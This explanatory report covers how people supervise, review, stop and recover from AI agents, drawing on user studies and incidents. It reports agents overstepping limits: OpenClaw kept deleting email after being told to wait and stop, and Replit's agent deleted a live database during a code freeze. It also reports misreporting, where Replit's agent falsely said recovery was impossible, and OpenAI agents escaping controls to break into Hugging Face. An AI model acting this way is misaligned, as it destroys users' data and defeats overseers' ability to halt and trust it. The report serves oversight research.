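Something other than closer watching may explain the rise in interruptions. In a session without prompts, a user who wants to stop a step can't click "deny" and has to interrupt instead, so some interruptions would replace refusals. Anthropic itself points out that experienced users may take on harder tasks, which need more human input, and that the product's default settings push beginners towards approving each step.

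The most experienced users are also an unusual group. The approval data covered people who had signed up after 19 September 2025, five months before Anthropic published the study, so a user had to average about five sessions a day to reach 750. Such users may have been more willing to let an agent run from the beginning, in which case learning would not explain all of the difference between new and experienced users.

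The reasons people give for interrupting an agent also do not show how well experienced users would stop a harmful action. A Claude model sorted 500,000 interruptions by reason. The most common, at 32 percent, was to supply missing technical context or a correction, which shows that many people were following the work closely enough to correct it. In another 17 percent, the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much. Other people interrupted because they had enough help already or wanted to take the next step themselves. None of the common reasons that Anthropic lists is specifically about stopping a harmful action.

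The number of interventions is a poor measure of oversight. Among Anthropic's staff, the average number of interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3 between August and December 2025, while Claude's success rate on their hardest tasks doubled. A fall in interventions can mean that the agent needs less correction or that its operators have stopped paying attention, and a rise is equally ambiguous.

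Watching also protects less against some errors than approving does. An operator who has turned prompts off sees a deletion only when it is under way or finished. This may do little harm when work can be tested and restored from a record, as most code can, but the shop owner's emails to the accountant can't be. Anthropic notes that software is unusually well suited to such supervision, and that the shift to it may be slower or different in fields where checking the result takes as much expertise as producing it.

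To find out whether experienced users have a better strategy, a researcher would have to follow the same people from their first sessions onwards and give them tasks of similar difficulty, some containing known errors. The researcher could then record what share of the errors each person corrected before any damage was done, and how many harmless actions they stopped. If people caught at least as many errors after they turned the prompts off, the change would reflect a better strategy. If they interrupted more often but caught fewer of the errors that mattered, it would reflect less checking. Anthropic's logs already record when users interrupt, but someone would have to label the errors in uninterrupted sessions before the logs could be used this way.

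## Reviewing work the agent has finished

Operators who stop approving each action depend more on their final review of the work. That review is hardest when the work contains a silent defect, an error that causes no visible failure and passes the checks provided. The program still runs and produces totals, and the agent reports that it has finished.

Suppose an agent writes a program to calculate what each club member owes. The program should add up approved charges, subtract refunds and ignore cancelled charges, but it also ignores refunds. A member with a $40 charge and a $40 refund should owe nothing, but the program calculates a total of $40.

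To catch this, a reviewer first has to realise that the program might mishandle refunds. They then need a check that would reveal the mistake. Rerunning the example supplied with the task may not do so, and a test with a cancelled charge would give the right total even if the program mishandles refunds. Testing a charge with an equal refund would reveal the mistake, as would reading the relevant line of code. Lastly, the reviewer has to recognise that a total of $40 should be zero.

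Being able to write the program doesn't guarantee any of this. Anyone writing it has to think about refunds to decide how to handle them, but a reviewer can overlook them because the agent has already decided.

### What happened to 71 silent defects

In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) gave this billing task and five others to 36 people who knew at least basic Python. For each task, a coding agent wrote a single function. Participants could read and edit the code, run it on their own examples, question the agent, and run ready-made checks, which had to pass before they handed the work over. The researchers told them that these checks covered only basic functionality.

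Everyone did two rounds of three tasks. In each round, the agent's code was correct in one task, had a silent defect in another, and had an obvious error in the third. The obvious error made the checks fail, and a comment pointed to the problem. One silent-defect case produced no usable data, which left 71.

Dissanayake and colleagues measured oversight in three ways. Perceived oversight is how confident and how thorough participants said they had been. Behavioural oversight is what they visibly did to check the work, such as rereading the requirements or running their own tests. Effective oversight is whether they found and fixed the defect. The researchers then traced how far each silent-defect case got:

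| Stage reached | First round (36 cases) | Second round (35 cases) | Both (71 cases) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Some checking beyond the required checks | 33 | 32 | 65 |
| Checking aimed at a risk in this particular task | 18 | 22 | 40 |
| Evidence that could reveal the defect | 15 | 20 | 35 |
| Defect recognised | 11 | 19 | 30 |
| Defect fixed after all these stages | 9 | 17 | 26 |
| Defect fixed by any route | 10 | 18 | 28 |

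Participants did some extra checking in 92 percent of cases but fixed 39 percent of the defects. Most of the 43 failures came from not knowing what to look for. In 23 of them, participants did only generic checks, such as rerunning an example they already had or telling the agent to "check" its code without saying what to examine. In another six, they did no extra checking. In five more, they tested a plausible risk unrelated to the actual defect, as would happen if someone tested only cancelled charges in the billing task.

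Participants who found a relevant risk to test usually got the remaining steps right. They produced revealing evidence in 35 of 40 such cases, recognised the defect in 30 of those 35, and fixed it in 26 of those 30. In the five cases where they missed the defect, the evidence was on the screen but they misread it. Finding a relevant risk was the weakest step, with a success rate of 56 percent, compared with about 87 percent for each later step.

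These counts may make the first step look weaker than it was, because they depend on what participants visibly did. Someone could read the code closely, think about refunds and still miss the mistake without doing much that could be counted. Reading and thinking probably mattered, since participants were not typing for 62 percent of the time they spent on defects they fixed, compared with 43 percent for defects they didn't fix.

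The overall rate also depends heavily on which defects the researchers chose. Nine of 12 people fixed the billing program, but only one of 12 fixed a class timetable program that wrongly merged two classes when one began just as the other ended. An example with back-to-back classes would have exposed the defect, but a reviewer had to think of trying one.

### Confident and wrong

Participants seldom suspected that they had missed something. In 34 of the 43 unfixed cases (79 percent), they rated their confidence that the solution met every requirement at 4 or 5 out of 5. Average confidence was almost as high for missed defects as for fixed ones (4.12 against 4.30 in the first round, and 3.94 against 4.22 in the second), so a manager would have learned little by asking these reviewers whether they were sure.

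Participants' ratings of their own thoroughness were a slightly better guide, at least when compared with the same person's other ratings. Sixteen participants fixed one silent defect and missed the other, and on average they rated themselves nearly a point more thorough on the one they fixed. Participants also spent longer on the defects they caught (10.8 minutes against 5.8). But repairing a defect takes time, and having found one is a good reason to feel thorough, so these differences don't show that slowing down would have helped participants catch the defects they missed.

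*Programmers Are Poor and Overconfident Judges of LLM-Generated Assertions* (Kaufman and Murali, 2026) found the same misplaced confidence in a larger experiment with 86 Python programmers, about two-thirds of them professionals. Each programmer saw short functions with assertions written by a language model. An assertion is a line of code that raises an error if a stated condition is false, and some researchers hope people will review assertions instead of whole programs.

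The programmers accepted 74 percent of the sound assertions but rejected only 49 percent of the faulty ones, no better than chance. Their confidence averaged about 4 out of 5 for both kinds. Their sensitivity, as signal detection theory defines it, was about 0.6, close to that of an operator who can barely tell threats from safe commands. One faulty assertion, about a function that lists the items two lists have in common, failed only if an item appeared twice in a list. Of the programmers who saw it, 90 percent judged it correct.

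A short explanation in English did not help overall. When an explanation left out part of what the assertion required, people were more confident than with no explanation, and less accurate than with a complete one.

In a follow-up in which ten programmers thought aloud, assertions tended to be easier when the programmers could compare them with the function's description clause by clause. This comparison works when a requirement is plainly missing. It is less useful when each clause looks right and the reviewer has to think of a case that breaks it, like the list with a repeated item.

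Trust in AI may contribute to this confidence. Ma, Koedinger and colleagues (2026), in *Impact of Expertise and Trust on AI-assisted Work*, watched 20 professionals at a large technology company use an agent for data analysis. Those who had said beforehand that they trusted AI with such work were much more confident in the result, but graders did not rate their work any higher. Of the 12 participants with little expertise in data science, seven were less involved in supervising the agent than they had predicted, and none were more involved.

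### Learning from failures

Between the two rounds of *Looks Fine to Me*, participants saw how their first three solutions had done. In the second round they fixed 18 of 35 silent defects, up from 10 of 36 in the first. They were no more likely to do extra checking, but they recognised many more defects. The increases in recognition and fixes remained statistically significant after the researchers allowed for differences between tasks. The smaller rises in targeted checking and revealing evidence were not significant.

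Feedback may have made participants better reviewers, or it may only have alerted them that some of the tasks contained traps, as one participant said in an interview. The correct, silently flawed and visibly failing code also came in the same order in both rounds, so an alert participant could have guessed which task to distrust. Practice with the interface may also explain the improvement. Participants' average confidence on these tasks fell only slightly, from 4.17 to 4.09.

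Visible failures had a less certain effect. In earlier interviews by the same researchers, several people said that an obvious mistake had made them start checking again. For one of them, the mistake was a citation to an article that didn't exist. In the experiment, participants fixed 12 of the 24 silent defects that came directly after a visible failure, but only 1 of 11 when a correct task came in between.

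As Dissanayake and colleagues say, the evidence that renewed attention fades quickly is only suggestive, since the 11 cases came from six people. Participants also fixed about 39 percent of the silent defects that came before the visible failure, so the 50 percent they fixed straight after one is only a modest improvement. The later rate of one in 11 is more striking. A single success may have been enough to make people less attentive, which would fit the research on complacency, or those six people may have been weaker reviewers.

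An operator at work rarely gets feedback this quickly. The owner of a club with the faulty billing program might hear about the fault weeks later from an annoyed member, and by then might not connect the complaint with a review that had felt thorough.

### The shortcuts developers take

Professional developers review programs much larger than a single function, often under time pressure. In July and August 2025, Dhanorkar and colleagues asked their 17 interviewees how they oversaw coding agents, and sorted the answers into four forms of work. The first was a priori control, in which developers set limits and wrote standing instructions before a job. The second was co-planning, in which they agreed on an approach with the agent and split the job into small pieces. The other two were real-time monitoring and post hoc review of the result.

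The developers talked most about reviewing results and seldom monitored agents in real time. The researchers suspect the small jobs finished too quickly to be worth watching. One developer, who had to be able to explain the code in meetings, read and approved every line. Another was happy to let an agent "run wild" on a prototype.

Reviewing was slow because the developers hadn't written the code. One spent a long time working out how to change a font size. An agent asked to fix one thing might alter others, so the developer had to review the code again after each attempt.

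Many therefore took shortcuts. Some read the agent's plan and assumed that the agent had followed it, which saves a lot of reading but misses any departure from the plan. Others relied on passing tests, but code with a silent defect also passes its tests. One developer argued that if people took full responsibility for the tests and made them complete, nobody would need to look at the code. That may be true, but a complete set of tests for the billing program has to include a refund, so somebody would still have to think of refunds earlier, when deciding what to test.

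A third shortcut was to skim the output or the agent's summary for anything odd. Skimming can catch a missing file or a pointless function, but not a plausible line that does the wrong thing. The developers also tended to trust agents more in areas they knew little about. One had released a feature written in Go, a language they had not known a month before. They had reviewed every line, and the code "looked legit". Another gave the same request to two agents and felt safer when the answers agreed, though two models can easily misinterpret a request in the same way.

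Dhanorkar and colleagues regard these habits as necessary adaptations rather than laziness, because nobody could inspect everything an agent produces and still save time by using one. That is fair, but we cannot tell from the interviews how many defects developers miss by taking these shortcuts. Twelve of the 17 developers worked at Microsoft, as did the researchers, and the jobs they delegated were fairly small. Longer jobs would presumably make the shortcuts more tempting.

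Data analysts also seem to start from the agent's account of its work. In *How Do Analysts Understand and Verify AI-Assisted Data Analyses?* (2023), 22 analysts usually began by following the steps the AI system had taken, and turned to the data once they noticed an issue. That order is sensible when something looks wrong, but a silent defect shows no sign, so a reviewer may never check the data.

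### A right answer from a wrong method

Passi and Singh observed a laboratory team that was testing how well agents such as Claude Code and Codex handle ordinary tasks in computational biology. The tasks were outside software development, although the agents still did them by writing code. In one task, the agent received data from videos of fruit flies and had to compare the flies' speed when a small light was on and when it was off. The accepted method is to calculate an average for each fly and then average across the flies.

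The agent passed because its figures fell within the permitted margin of error. The team had to look at how it had reached those figures to discover that it had used a single fly to represent the whole group, and that this fly happened to move at close to the average speed.

Checking the final number could not have exposed the shortcut, because the number was acceptable. The reviewer had to look at the procedure and know that flies differ too much for one to represent the rest well. With another batch of flies, the same shortcut could have given a badly wrong answer.

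Another task was to label when a walking fly's leg was on the ground and when it was in the air. To check this, the lead researcher plotted the positions of the left and right front legs as two lines, which should move in opposition because a walking fly alternates its legs. If they didn't, something had gone wrong before the labelling started. The test takes seconds, but only somebody who knows how flies walk would think of it.

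Knowing about flies does not help a reviewer anticipate some programming mistakes. Python numbers the items in a list from zero, while MATLAB, another language common in laboratories, numbers them from one. If an agent moves data between the two without adjusting for this, every label can end up one video frame away from the movement it describes. The program runs without errors and the plot still looks right. To anticipate this mistake, a reviewer needs to know about programming languages.

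The team could check the agents' work against reference results. A scientist who uses an agent to get a new result has none, so would depend even more on knowledge this specific to catch a mistake.

### Knowing the work or knowing agents

Many researchers believe that a reviewer's knowledge of the subject matters most. *What Does It Take to Research with AI?* (2026), a review of the skills researchers need, found that domain expertise together with oversight of AI outputs was the competency its sources named most often. This finding measures how common the view is, not whether it is correct. Testing the view requires comparing how much subject knowledge and familiarity with agents each help a reviewer.

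*Looks Fine to Me* comes closest to doing so. Participants who rated themselves beginners in Python fixed 16.7 percent of the silent defects, intermediate programmers 39.1 percent, and advanced programmers 57.1 percent. Participants who often delegated long jobs to AI agents were not detectably more thorough or more successful than those who rarely did.

But only six people rated themselves as beginners and only seven as advanced programmers. With 36 people, a correlation has to reach about 0.33 to be statistically significant, and the one for Python skill was 0.34. The study could easily have missed a real but smaller benefit from experience with agents.

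Python skill is also not quite the same as knowledge of the subject. Everyone in the experiment presumably knew what a refund was, but the advanced programmers knew Python better, which makes it easier to read the agent's code and write a test. A shop owner, by contrast, understands refunds well but knows no Python.

Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) suggests that knowing the task matters more than having a job in software. The study used a Claude model to rate how much each user seemed to know about the task in about 400,000 Claude Code sessions. An accountant who had never used Python but knew exactly which rules the accounts must follow would count as an expert. Novices reached "verified success" in 15 percent of sessions, and users rated intermediate or higher did so in 28 to 33 percent. Among sessions that produced code, the success rate was 34 percent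 for people in software-related occupations and 29 percent for everyone else.

These figures are better evidence about directing an agent than about checking its work. The model rated expertise partly by what users asked Claude to verify and by who corrected whom, so a careful reviewer would tend to be rated as an expert. "Verified success" required a sign such as passing tests, saved changes or the user's approval, and work with an unnoticed defect can have all three. Anthropic also did not compare subject knowledge with experience of using agents.

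The study by Ma and colleagues did look for a silent defect. Participants had 30 minutes to build a model that predicts which employees will leave a company, using data that didn't record who had left, as the instructions mentioned. Left to itself, the agent usually invented a substitute from the available variables, for example by treating people with few meetings as leavers, and then trained the model to predict that substitute from the same variables. Such a model seems to be right at least 90 percent of the time, but the figure is meaningless because the predictions were never checked against who actually left.

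Fifteen participants got as far as training a model. Eleven of them, seven of the nine novices and four of the six experts, built a model with this flaw and didn't notice it. Only two participants recognised the problem or deliberately avoided it, and both were data scientists. This suggests that expertise helps but is far from sufficient. However, the study's expertise score included how often people did data science with AI assistance, so the result doesn't separate knowledge of the subject from familiarity with AI.

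The experts also had to apply what they knew. One gave the job to three helper agents, chose not to look at their intermediate work, and ran out of time before reviewing the result. On average, participants who understood their own analysis well had finished less than half as much of the task as those who did not, so careful review meant getting less done. Two novices completed the whole task and had agents check the work, but neither discovered the flaw. One had asked whether the work met all the requirements, and the other had told agents to criticise each other.

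Other results give less reason to rely on expertise of any kind. Kaufman and Murali found no evidence that programming experience, Python expertise or use of language models predicted who judged assertions correctly. Most of their participants had at least moderate Python skills, which may have hidden a difference between beginners and more skilled programmers. Skill may also matter more when people have to decide what to test, as in *Looks Fine to Me*, than when they are given a specific statement to judge, as in Kaufman and Murali's study. In *EduPanel* (2026), experts who checked an AI system's assessments of teaching videos caught 44 percent of the planted errors and objected to 10 percent of the correct assessments.

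The evidence moderately supports the idea that knowing the work helps people review it, but it does not support the idea that using agents a lot makes them better reviewers. It does not establish that subject knowledge matters more than experience with agents. To test this, researchers would have to give the same defects to subject experts who have never used an agent and to heavy users of agents who are new to the subject, and measure command of the medium separately.

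## Stopping an agent and undoing the damage

An operator who notices a mistake while the agent is still working can stop the agent and repair what it has already done without waiting for the final review. Both take skill, which the operator usually needs suddenly, after minutes or hours of doing something else.

### Losing track of the work

Situation awareness is a person's ability to perceive what a system is doing, understand what it means, and project what will happen next. Suppose the shop owner glances at the agent's log. Perception is seeing that files are disappearing from the receipts folder, understanding is realising that they are originals and not copies, and projection is seeing that the agent will reach last year's tax records within a minute. An owner who only perceives the deletions has no reason to stop the agent quickly.

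People who hand a task to a machine tend to lose some situation awareness and are then poorly prepared to take over when the machine fails. Endsley and Kiris (1995) studied this "out-of-the-loop" problem by automating a navigation task with an expert system, a program that applies rules drawn from specialists' knowledge. Low situation awareness was associated with slower decisions after the expert system failed. The loss of awareness depended heavily on how much control people had kept over the task.

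Fading skills, complacency and changes in feedback can all contribute to the problem. Endsley and Kiris concluded that the most likely cause of the lost awareness in their experiment was the shift from active to passive processing, as when a person looks at a route the computer chose instead of working one out. If so, an operator could read every line of an agent's log and still understand the state of the folder less well than if they had sorted it themselves.

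A navigation task is only a rough model for supervising an agent. In slides on aviation, Endsley lists two parts of the out-of-the-loop problem: detecting that the system has failed and working out what state it is in. Both may be harder for an agent's operator, because an agent seldom signals its own mistakes and may have taken dozens of steps since the operator last looked.

### Where the time goes

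Besides noticing an error, understanding it, choosing a control and using it in time, an operator has to confirm that the agent has really stopped and restore what it changed. Each step can cause delay:

| Step | What the operator has to do | What causes delay |
|---|---|---|
| Notice | See that something may be wrong | The operator is working in another window or is away from the computer |
| Diagnose | Work out what the agent is doing and whether it is a mistake | The log shows commands the operator can't read |
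| Find the control | Know what halts this particular agent | The stop command has an unfamiliar name or works only on another device |
| Execute | Use the control correctly | The operator gets the wording wrong, or the agent finishes its current command first |
| Confirm | Check that nothing is still running | A background process carries on after the agent stops replying |
| Restore | Recover what the agent changed | The operator doesn't know what changed or whether a copy exists |

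While the agent is running, these delays add up. If it destroys files at a steady rate, then:

files lost = rate × (time to notice + time to diagnose + time to find the control + time to execute)

Suppose an agent is deleting one receipt a second from a folder of 400. The owner takes 60 seconds to notice, 60 to diagnose the problem, 90 to find the stop command and 10 to use it, by which time the agent has deleted 220 receipts. An owner who had learned the command beforehand might find it in five seconds and lose 135. But if the command has no effect and the owner walks away without checking, the agent will delete all 400.

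At a hundred receipts a second, the agent would empty the folder in four seconds, and neither owner would have time to save anything, however competent they were. Knowing how to stop an agent is most valuable when the agent does damage slowly or continues for a long time.

### An agent that kept deleting email

In February 2026, Summer Yue, director of alignment at Meta's Superintelligence Labs, asked OpenClaw, an open-source AI agent, to look through her email and suggest what to archive or delete. OpenClaw runs on the user's own computer, in this case a Mac mini, and takes instructions through chat apps. Yue told it "don't action until I tell you to", but it began deleting emails anyway.

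Willison (2026) describes screenshots of the chat that Yue published. At 6:00 pm Yue asked the agent what was going on. At 6:01 she wrote "Do not do that", at 6:02 "Stop don't do anything", and at 6:03 "STOP OPENCLAW". The agent kept running commands, and one of them included a note to keep looping until everything old was gone. Yue ran to the Mac mini.

Yue stopped the agent only by killing all the processes on the computer, according to The Daily Star's *OpenClaw goes rogue on Meta exec, deletes emails without permission*. By then the agent had trashed or archived hundreds of messages. She had recognised the mistake within a minute of her first question and spent the rest of the time looking for a control that worked.

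Yue blames the deletions on compaction, the software's shortening of a conversation that has grown too long. Her large inbox triggered compaction, and the shortened version left out the instruction to wait. That instruction was only text in the prompt and no permission rule enforced it, so once it was gone, nothing required the agent to ask before deleting.

Compaction is a plausible explanation, but it comes from Yue herself. Windows Central's *Meta's safety director handed OpenClaw AI agents the keys to her emails* reports that she had also tried to delete every "be proactive" instruction from the agent's settings files, and told other users that she might have missed something. When Yue later asked the agent whether it remembered her instruction, it replied that it did, and that it had violated it. This is weak evidence against compaction, because Yue had repeated the instruction in her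 question.

The chat app was a separate problem because a typed request to stop normally becomes more text for the model to read, and the model may not follow it. When someone kills the process instead, the operating system ends the program regardless of what the model would have done next.

OpenClaw did have a stop command that worked from a chat, but it recognised only a few messages. A later code change, OpenClaw's *fix(auto-reply): expand standalone stop phrases*, shows the old list: "/stop", "stop", "esc", "abort", "wait", "exit" and "interrupt". The software compared the whole message with this list, so none of Yue's messages matched. If she was running a version with this list, sending just "stop" from her phone should have ended the run.

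Yue probably was, because the developers expanded the list just after her posts. Their code change added "stop openclaw" and "stop don't do anything". The next test version also added "do not do that", according to its release notes (OpenClaw, 2026), so all three of Yue's orders would now count as stop commands.

An operator still has to know the difference between stopping the agent and redirecting it. OpenClaw's *Chat commands, aborting tasks, and stopping a run* explains that, by default, messages other than stop commands "steer" the agent during a run, which means the model receives them the next time the software calls it. According to OpenClaw's page on message handling, steering does not abort a tool that is already running, so a message sent during a long deletion command may reach the model after the emails are gone. Users can set any new message to abort the run, but they have to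 do so beforehand.

Background processes need their own kill command, which the same help page tells users to ask the agent to run. An operator who has just lost confidence in the agent may not want to rely on it for this. Another command, typed on the host computer, shuts down the Gateway, the program through which the agent operates. Confusing this command with the chat's "/stop" is a common mistake, according to the how-to site AllThings.How.

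Yue called the episode a "rookie mistake". The agent had worked well for weeks on what she called a toy inbox, and she had become overconfident. By her account, the toy inbox, unlike the real one, never triggered compaction, so more weeks of success on it would not have revealed the problem. Testing on a full-size copy of the real inbox might have revealed it without putting any email at risk. The agent's success also gave Yue little reason to practise the stop command, which would have taken a few seconds.

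The damage may have been less severe than the word "deleted" suggests. The commands in the screenshots were for Gmail, which keeps messages in the trash for 30 days, according to Google's *Restore a user's permanently deleted email*. Archived messages leave the inbox but stay in the account. Yue could probably have recovered most of the messages, though she would have had to separate those the agent had archived from those she had archived herself. Other damage is permanent. The Daily Star also cites a Bloomberg report about Chris Boyd, a software engineer whose OpenClaw agent sent more than 500 unsolicited messages from his iMessage account. Stopping that agent sooner would have reduced the number of messages sent, but nothing could have undone the ones people had already read.

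### A deleted database and a false statement about recovery

In the inbox case, the main difficulty was stopping the agent. In July 2025, Jason Lemkin instead faced damage that was already done and that the agent's messages described as permanent.

Lemkin, who founded the software entrepreneurs' community SaaStr, was building an app with Replit, whose agent writes and runs the program. The Register's *Vibe coding service Replit deleted user's production database* (2025) reports that he had told the agent not to change any code without permission. The agent still deleted the production database, which held the app's real data. Like Yue's request to wait, Lemkin's "code freeze" was an instruction to the model and did not lock the database.

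Lemkin asked the agent about rollback, which returns a project to an earlier saved state. The agent replied that rollback was impossible because it had destroyed all versions of the database. Lemkin then found that rollback did work, according to his posts on X, which LatestLY reproduced. Fortune (2025) reports that Lemkin thought the agent had either made up its answer or not known about the recovery options.

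The correct information was in Replit's quick-start guide, which The Stack pointed out already described a rollback that reversed database changes as well as code edits. A careful reader might still have hesitated, because the guide referred to the "development environment" and Lemkin had lost live data. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, later said the company had backups, according to California Insider's *AI Coding Platform Deletes Entire Company Database, Then Denies It*.

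An operator who took the agent at its word might have given up on recoverable data or spent days rebuilding it. The operator needed to know to check the agent's statement against an independent source, such as the service's documentation or support staff. It also helps to stop working until the question is settled, because Replit's rollback discards everything after the chosen checkpoint, and each further edit adds to the work that would be lost.

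Masad called the deletion "unacceptable" and said it should never have been possible. Replit announced it would automatically separate development databases from production ones, improve rollback, and add a mode in which the agent could plan without touching live code. The separation would protect even users who know nothing about databases, but better rollback would help only those who knew they could use it.

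### More than a day to notice

Operators can also notice a problem too late to stop it. In 2026, OpenAI agents escaped their intended controls and together broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* (2026) reports that OpenAI has since overhauled its response procedures. The company says its current monitoring would have alerted its security team more than a day before the break-in.

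If so, the agents showed signs of trouble long before they did the damage, and a person who saw those signs would have had plenty of time to act. But this is OpenAI's own judgement, made with hindsight, and a monitor that would have caught the last incident may miss the next one. Anthropic was also slow to notice, taking months to discover the break-ins by its own models.

OpenAI's new procedure also gives staff 30 minutes to diagnose an alert from the monitor, an AI system that reads the agents' written reasoning. They must pause the activity unless they establish in that time that the alert is a false alarm, so someone who can't decide has to stop the agent. Thirty minutes would have been far too long to save Yue's inbox, but it is short compared with the day or more that OpenAI says it could have had. The company eventually wants severe problems to trigger a shutdown without human involvement.

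Some newer stop controls cut off an agent's access to other systems. Axios describes one, Agent Kill Switch from Salesforce's MuleSoft, which lets an operator halt a single request, a session, an agent or a whole company account. It then blocks the agent's credentials, the passwords and keys it uses to reach those systems. Without valid credentials for a mailbox, an agent cannot delete email from it, even if its process is still running. MuleSoft says the order holds even if the agent tries to evade it, but this is the seller's own claim. Blocking credentials does not restore what the agent has already deleted.

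### Can incident reports be trusted?

Incidents like these become public because they are dramatic. Yue and Lemkin both posted about theirs on X, and their jobs made their stories more interesting. Someone whose agent stops when told to has no incident to report. We can't calculate a failure rate from the reported failures without knowing how often people try to stop agents. Some failures also go unreported because the operators never notice the damage.

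Public records of incidents can also be inaccurate. The OECD runs a monitor of AI incidents and labels its summaries as AI-generated. Its entry on the Replit case, *Replit AI Coding Tool Deletes Live Production Database and Fakes Data* (2025), refers to "permanent data loss", although Lemkin got his data back. Another entry, *Meta AI Director's Emails Deleted by Rogue OpenClaw AI Agent*, states that the agent deleted hundreds of emails, but the AI Incident Database's *Summer Yue* page describes the same event as an attempt to delete them. Counting such entries would give a poor estimate of lost data.

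A more serious objection is that these stories blame the operator for defects in the product. In the comments on Slashdot's *Meta AI Security Researcher Said an OpenClaw Agent Ran Amok* (2026), several readers called Yue incompetent, while others blamed badly written software or suspected a publicity stunt. Yue's own phrase, "rookie mistake", encourages readers to blame the operator.

Much of the fault lay with the products. OpenClaw's software apparently discarded a safety instruction and then failed to recognise "STOP OPENCLAW" as an order to stop. Replit let an agent reach the live database of the app it was developing. More skilled operators might have avoided some of this by limiting the agent's access, but it is unreasonable to expect every user to anticipate such defects.

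Even when a product is defective, its operator may also have a competence gap, because a more skilled person might have done better with the same controls. Someone who knew OpenClaw's stop words could probably have ended Yue's run from the phone at 6:01, and someone who knew how Replit's rollback worked would have used it without asking the agent. Both operators lacked specific knowledge they needed to use the controls. That doesn't make them responsible for the gap, and OpenClaw's developers narrowed it by changing the software to accept what people naturally type.

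The Yue case is good evidence that a capable, technically informed person can watch an agent do damage and not know how to stop it from the device in their hand. One such case is enough to show that a user with a stop command is not always in control, but it doesn't show how often this happens. Users of coding agents commonly interrupt them, but those interruptions don't settle the question because most of them are not emergencies.

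### Surveys of organisations

The largest relevant survey on halting AI systems comes from ISACA, an association for professionals in IT audit, security and related fields, which polled more than 3,400 of them. Fifty-six percent did not know how quickly they could halt an AI system after a security incident, 32 percent believed they could do it within 60 minutes, and 7 percent thought it would take longer (ISACA, 2026). According to ISACA's later summary of the poll, only 12 percent said their organisation had a documented and regularly tested process for shutting down or overriding AI systems.

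These answers suggest that some of the confidence is untested. Even if all of the 12 percent with a documented and regularly tested process expected to halt a system within an hour, a fifth of all respondents expected the same without such a process. An hour is also a long time when an agent can trash hundreds of emails in minutes.

The 56 percent figure measures what respondents knew, and an auditor who doesn't know how long a shutdown would take may work beside an engineer who does. The question also covered AI systems in general, so a respondent may have been thinking of a customer-service chatbot. ISACA sells courses and credentials in AI auditing, security and risk, so it has an interest in showing that organisations are unprepared. Even so, if security and audit staff don't know how long a shutdown would take, their organisation may lose time in an emergency finding out whom to ask.

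A survey of 230 US banking professionals in the first half of 2026 calls for more caution. Wolters Kluwer, which sells compliance software to banks, asked respondents which area of AI risk their bank was least prepared for. Thirty-four percent chose kill-switch protocols and 38 percent chose reporting AI failures to regulators. The trade newspaper American Banker added the two figures together and treated "least prepared" as "lacking" in its headline, *72% of banks lack AI model 'kill switches,' failure reporting*. A respondent whose bank had a working kill switch could still have chosen kill-switch protocols, and one whose bank had none could have chosen reporting.

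Both surveys collected opinions from professionals at organisations, and neither measured how long it took anyone to halt a running system. They therefore give no estimate of how many people who run an agent on their own computer know how to stop it.

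## Losing oversight skills and keeping them through practice

Someone who can check an agent's work today may lose that ability within three years if the agent does all of the work in the meantime. A shop owner who adds up receipts by hand would notice a monthly total that was $300 too high. After two years of reading the agent's summaries instead, the owner may no longer know what a normal month looks like.

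### Bainbridge's argument

The classic account of this problem comes from the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge, who wrote mainly about factories and power stations. Bainbridge (1983), in *Ironies of Automation*, argued from three premises:

1. Automation takes over the routine work. Designers automate what they can and leave people with the rest, which is mostly watching the system and taking over when it fails.
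2. Routine work is what keeps people skilled. Physical skills deteriorate without use, people recall knowledge more easily when they use it often, and they develop a working knowledge of a process only by acting on it and seeing what happens.
3. The cases left to the operator are rare and hard. By the time someone has to take over, something has probably gone wrong, and the usual actions may not work.

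The operator needs more skill than usual when they are most out of practice. Bainbridge gives the example of moving an industrial process to a new level. An experienced operator does it smoothly with a few actions, while a novice overshoots in one direction and then the other. An expert who has spent a long time only watching the process may overshoot too, and then can't tell whether the odd readings come from a fault or from their own clumsiness.

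How far this applies to agents depends on how often they fail. Bainbridge notes that operators who deal with alarms all day get plenty of practice, so the most successful automation may need the greatest investment in training. Operators stay in practice if their agent makes an obvious mistake every hour, but not if it makes one a year.

Bainbridge also worried about the next generation of operators, who would never have run a plant by hand. The automated plants of 1983 relied on former manual operators, who were "riding on their skills". An accountant who did the books for twenty years before getting an agent may need only a refresher if their skills decay, but a trainee who has always had an agent may never develop those skills and would have to learn the work from the beginning. To detect decay, researchers must test the same people before and after a period of using the automation. To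 find out whether a skill fails to form, they can compare people who learn with the automation and people who learn without it.

### Airline pilots without their automation

Pilots have supervised automation for decades. In *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit*, Casner, Geven and colleagues (2014) tested what 16 pilots could still do without it. All flew the Boeing 747-400 for US airlines, and they averaged nearly 18,000 flight hours. In a NASA simulator, they flew with different amounts of automation while a copilot working for the researchers followed orders but offered no advice.

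The 16 pilots' physical flying skills had mostly lasted. On the arrival part of the flight, with the autopilot off and no display showing them how to steer, they strayed off course in 1 of 48 assignments. They missed 7 of 48 assigned speeds, compared with 4 of 48 on autopilot, a difference that could be due to chance. Only two of the pilots said they practised flying this way at least sometimes.

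Navigation was much worse. The pilots had all learned to navigate by radio beacons, but none still practised it, because a computer now tracks the aircraft's position and steers it from point to point. Nearly all could still tune in a beacon and fly to it, but four failed to begin a descent to an altitude they had just read aloud from the chart, and three went below the minimum safe altitude for the approach. Seven were at least two nautical miles off in locating the point where a pilot who can't land must give up the approach. Only one pilot made no navigation errors of this kind.

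The researchers also introduced three instrument faults after secretly disabling the automatic warnings:

| Faulty instrument | Pilots who noted a problem | Checked other instruments | Strayed or triggered a stall warning | Diagnosed the fault |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Altimeter | 16 | 11 | 12 | 13 |
| Heading indicator | 15 | 10 | 6 | 9 |
| All airspeed indicators | 16 | 15 | 15 | 15 |

The pilots almost always noticed that something was wrong but had more difficulty deciding what to do. All five who failed to check another altimeter left their assigned altitude. When the airspeed reading was false, half of the pilots triggered the stall warning four or more times before they sorted out the problem.

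Casner and colleagues cite a 1971 experiment that found a matching pattern in pilots who stopped flying altogether for four months. The pilots kept their hand-eye skills but got much worse at remembering procedures and keeping track of the flight. This is discouraging for the oversight of agents, which requires hardly any hand-eye skill. The operator has to remember what the job involves, know how far it has got and recognise when something doesn't fit.

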